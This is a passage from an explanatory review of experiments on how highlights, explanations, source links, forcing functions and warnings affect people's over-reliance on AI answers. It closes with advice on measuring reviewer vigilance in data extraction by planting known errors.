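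The explanations were at an unfair disadvantage as an aid to checking, because the researchers told participants that another AI would check each answer but had instructed the model to justify the answer. A model that argued for and against each answer might do less harm.

### Highlighted evidence can mislead too

People can miss errors even when a system makes no explicit recommendation. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the key facts in a question and mark where their answers used those facts. The tasks were arithmetic problems and questions about short passages. In an experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers from a pool in which half were wrong. The students were split into two groups, which both saw the full question and the model's reasoning and differed only in whether they saw the highlights.

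| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights worked 24% faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. If the published spreads are standard deviations across two groups of about 31 students, chance could easily explain why students with highlights did better on right answers, but probably not why they did worse on wrong ones.

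Part of that loss may come from the scoring. Students had two minutes per answer, and the researchers recorded a time-out as a judgement that the answer was wrong. The slower group probably ran out of time more often, and when the answer was in fact wrong, the time-out was scored as a correct judgement.

One of the errors that students accepted shows how highlighting can misdirect a reader. A passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter, and the question asked how many there were. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". The third appeared a few lines later. Highlighting the sentence about follow-up in a trial report could likewise draw a reviewer's attention away from a table on the same page.

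Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on most of the study's datasets, because the models usually answer correctly. At the rates in the table, highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time, but people still accept about 60% more of its errors than they would without highlights. A team that judged the interface by overall accuracy would then choose highlights and leave more errors in the data.

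### Whether people open the evidence at all

Opening a link to a source takes a reviewer more work than reading a passage on the screen. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how many people follow such links. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. The system's answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither.

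| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but people who had only links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong.

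Of the 308 people, 189 (61%) didn't click on any of the links. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they hadn't. Those who clicked may have been more suspicious or careful to begin with, so the clicks may not explain the whole difference. Even people who opened a source often gave the wrong answer, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may not have found the right part of the page, a problem that a short excerpt could solve.

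Readers can also accept an answer that the short text beside it contradicts. Three of the wrong answers had explanations that undermined them. For instance, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three such questions. Still, the result suggests that reviewers may miss a mismatch between a value and the text beside it, particularly when noticing it takes a little arithmetic.

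People opened the evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which put it in the same window as the AI's answer. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false and two evidence documents they could click to open. For each claim, they chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

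Explanations again reduced checking. 83% of participants opened every document when they saw no explanation, compared with 57% when they saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less.

But opening the evidence often didn't prevent over-reliance. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and participants chose to use 35.7% of the wrong ones and 73.4% of the right ones. We can't tell from the experiment how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. Participants who chose "do more research" may also have just wanted more information, without having found the error.

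The three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, even though they used the evidence differently. In the study by Irons and colleagues, by contrast, people who were given explanations accepted 60% of wrong answers. One likely reason is that those explanations replaced the source text, while Warren and colleagues kept the evidence one click away and referred to specific parts of it in their explanations. Some participants said that reading an explanation helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Explanations may therefore do the most harm when readers have nothing to compare them with.

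### Showing evidence without a verdict

The most direct lesson from these experiments is to show the reviewer the value and its excerpt without any argument that the value is right, which takes a designer very little work. Some extraction prompts, including those for SLIDERS and the age-assurance review, ask the model for a reason as well as a quotation. The reason may help the model or a later audit, but the interface could hide it until the reviewer has made a decision.

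The extracted value is still a recommendation, and so is a mark such as "verified" or "corroborated". In EviSearch, the mark means only that the same model gave the same value on a second reading. A reviewer could easily treat such a mark as an independent second opinion, although no experiment here tested such marks.

### Judging before seeing the value

A stronger measure is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it interrupts the habit of accepting what is on the screen. Blanchard and colleagues include an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance. Their participants made decisions about nutrition, so the result may not apply to checking documents.

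In an early test, Warren and colleagues asked three people whether each claim was true. The three often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict. An auditor wants reviewers to concentrate on the evidence, so asking "How many people did the investigators analyse?" may produce a more careful reading than asking "Is 118 correct?"

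In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. They had first watched five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it, and saw signs that the students fixed on the answer and trusted the tables too much. Six people with food-science experience then used the new system, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer and traced discrepancies to their cause. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the participants caught more errors than they would have with the chat layout. The participants also had no way to check facts that were missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

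For extraction, a reviewer could read the field name and the excerpt and enter a value before seeing the system's. This takes longer than clicking "accept", and it works only if the excerpt fairly represents the document. A lay reviewer who sees the field "number analysed" above the sentence "112 completed follow-up" might well enter 112, even if the study analysed a different number. To avoid such errors, the reviewer would have to start from the document, which would lose most of the time the system saves. A team could reasonably do this only for a random sample and the fields where errors matter most.

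### Specific warnings

Telling people that AI can make mistakes seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. They found more promising results for warnings that describe where a system tends to fail, which made people better at detecting errors in three tasks.

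An extraction team can use its own audits to write warnings about specific errors. For example, a note beside the field might warn that the system often confuses the number who completed follow-up with the number analysed. This gives a lay reviewer some of an expert's knowledge. There is still little evidence that such warnings help, and a warning about one kind of error could make reviewers less alert to others.

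### Easy access to the document

Reviewers need the full document whenever an excerpt is too short, and in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article did best on lists and summaries. But that article was short, and searching a long trial report for every value would add much more than the 13 seconds that passages saved over the full article. It is probably better to show the excerpt first and let reviewers click to open the document at the right place, as in Mount Sinai's interface for reviewing patients' notes.

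The contrast between the two experiments on opening evidence supports putting the evidence in the same window, but it doesn't establish how much this helps, because the tasks differed and the fact-checking participants may have taken theirs more seriously. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the later online experiment. Both studies used ordinary links, so how much people check evidently depends on more than the number of clicks required. The earlier group may well have been more careful because they were being watched.

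### Measuring vigilance with planted errors

In all these experiments, between 30% and 50% of the answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of a good extraction system. A reviewer who has approved a hundred correct values in a row may pay less attention to the next one. A team can measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch by hiding some known errors among the real values.

Suppose the team with 6,000 extracted values plants 50 errors, and reviewers catch 40 of them, a detection rate *d* of 80%. They also find *R* = 240 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

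real errors remaining = *R*(1 − *d*) / *d* = 240 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 60

Wilson's formula gives a detection rate of between 67% and 89%, so the number of errors remaining could be from about 30 to 120. Planting more errors would narrow the range but give reviewers more to read. The team also has to keep a list of the planted values and remove them before anyone uses the data.

The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as the real ones. A random wrong number with an unrelated excerpt would be too easy to catch, so the team would overestimate how careful its reviewers are. The team would do better to reuse the system's real mistakes from an earlier audit with their original excerpts, such as 112 with the sentence about follow-up. The test still can't include errors that every earlier reviewer missed, so the true detection rate is probably somewhat lower than the measured one.
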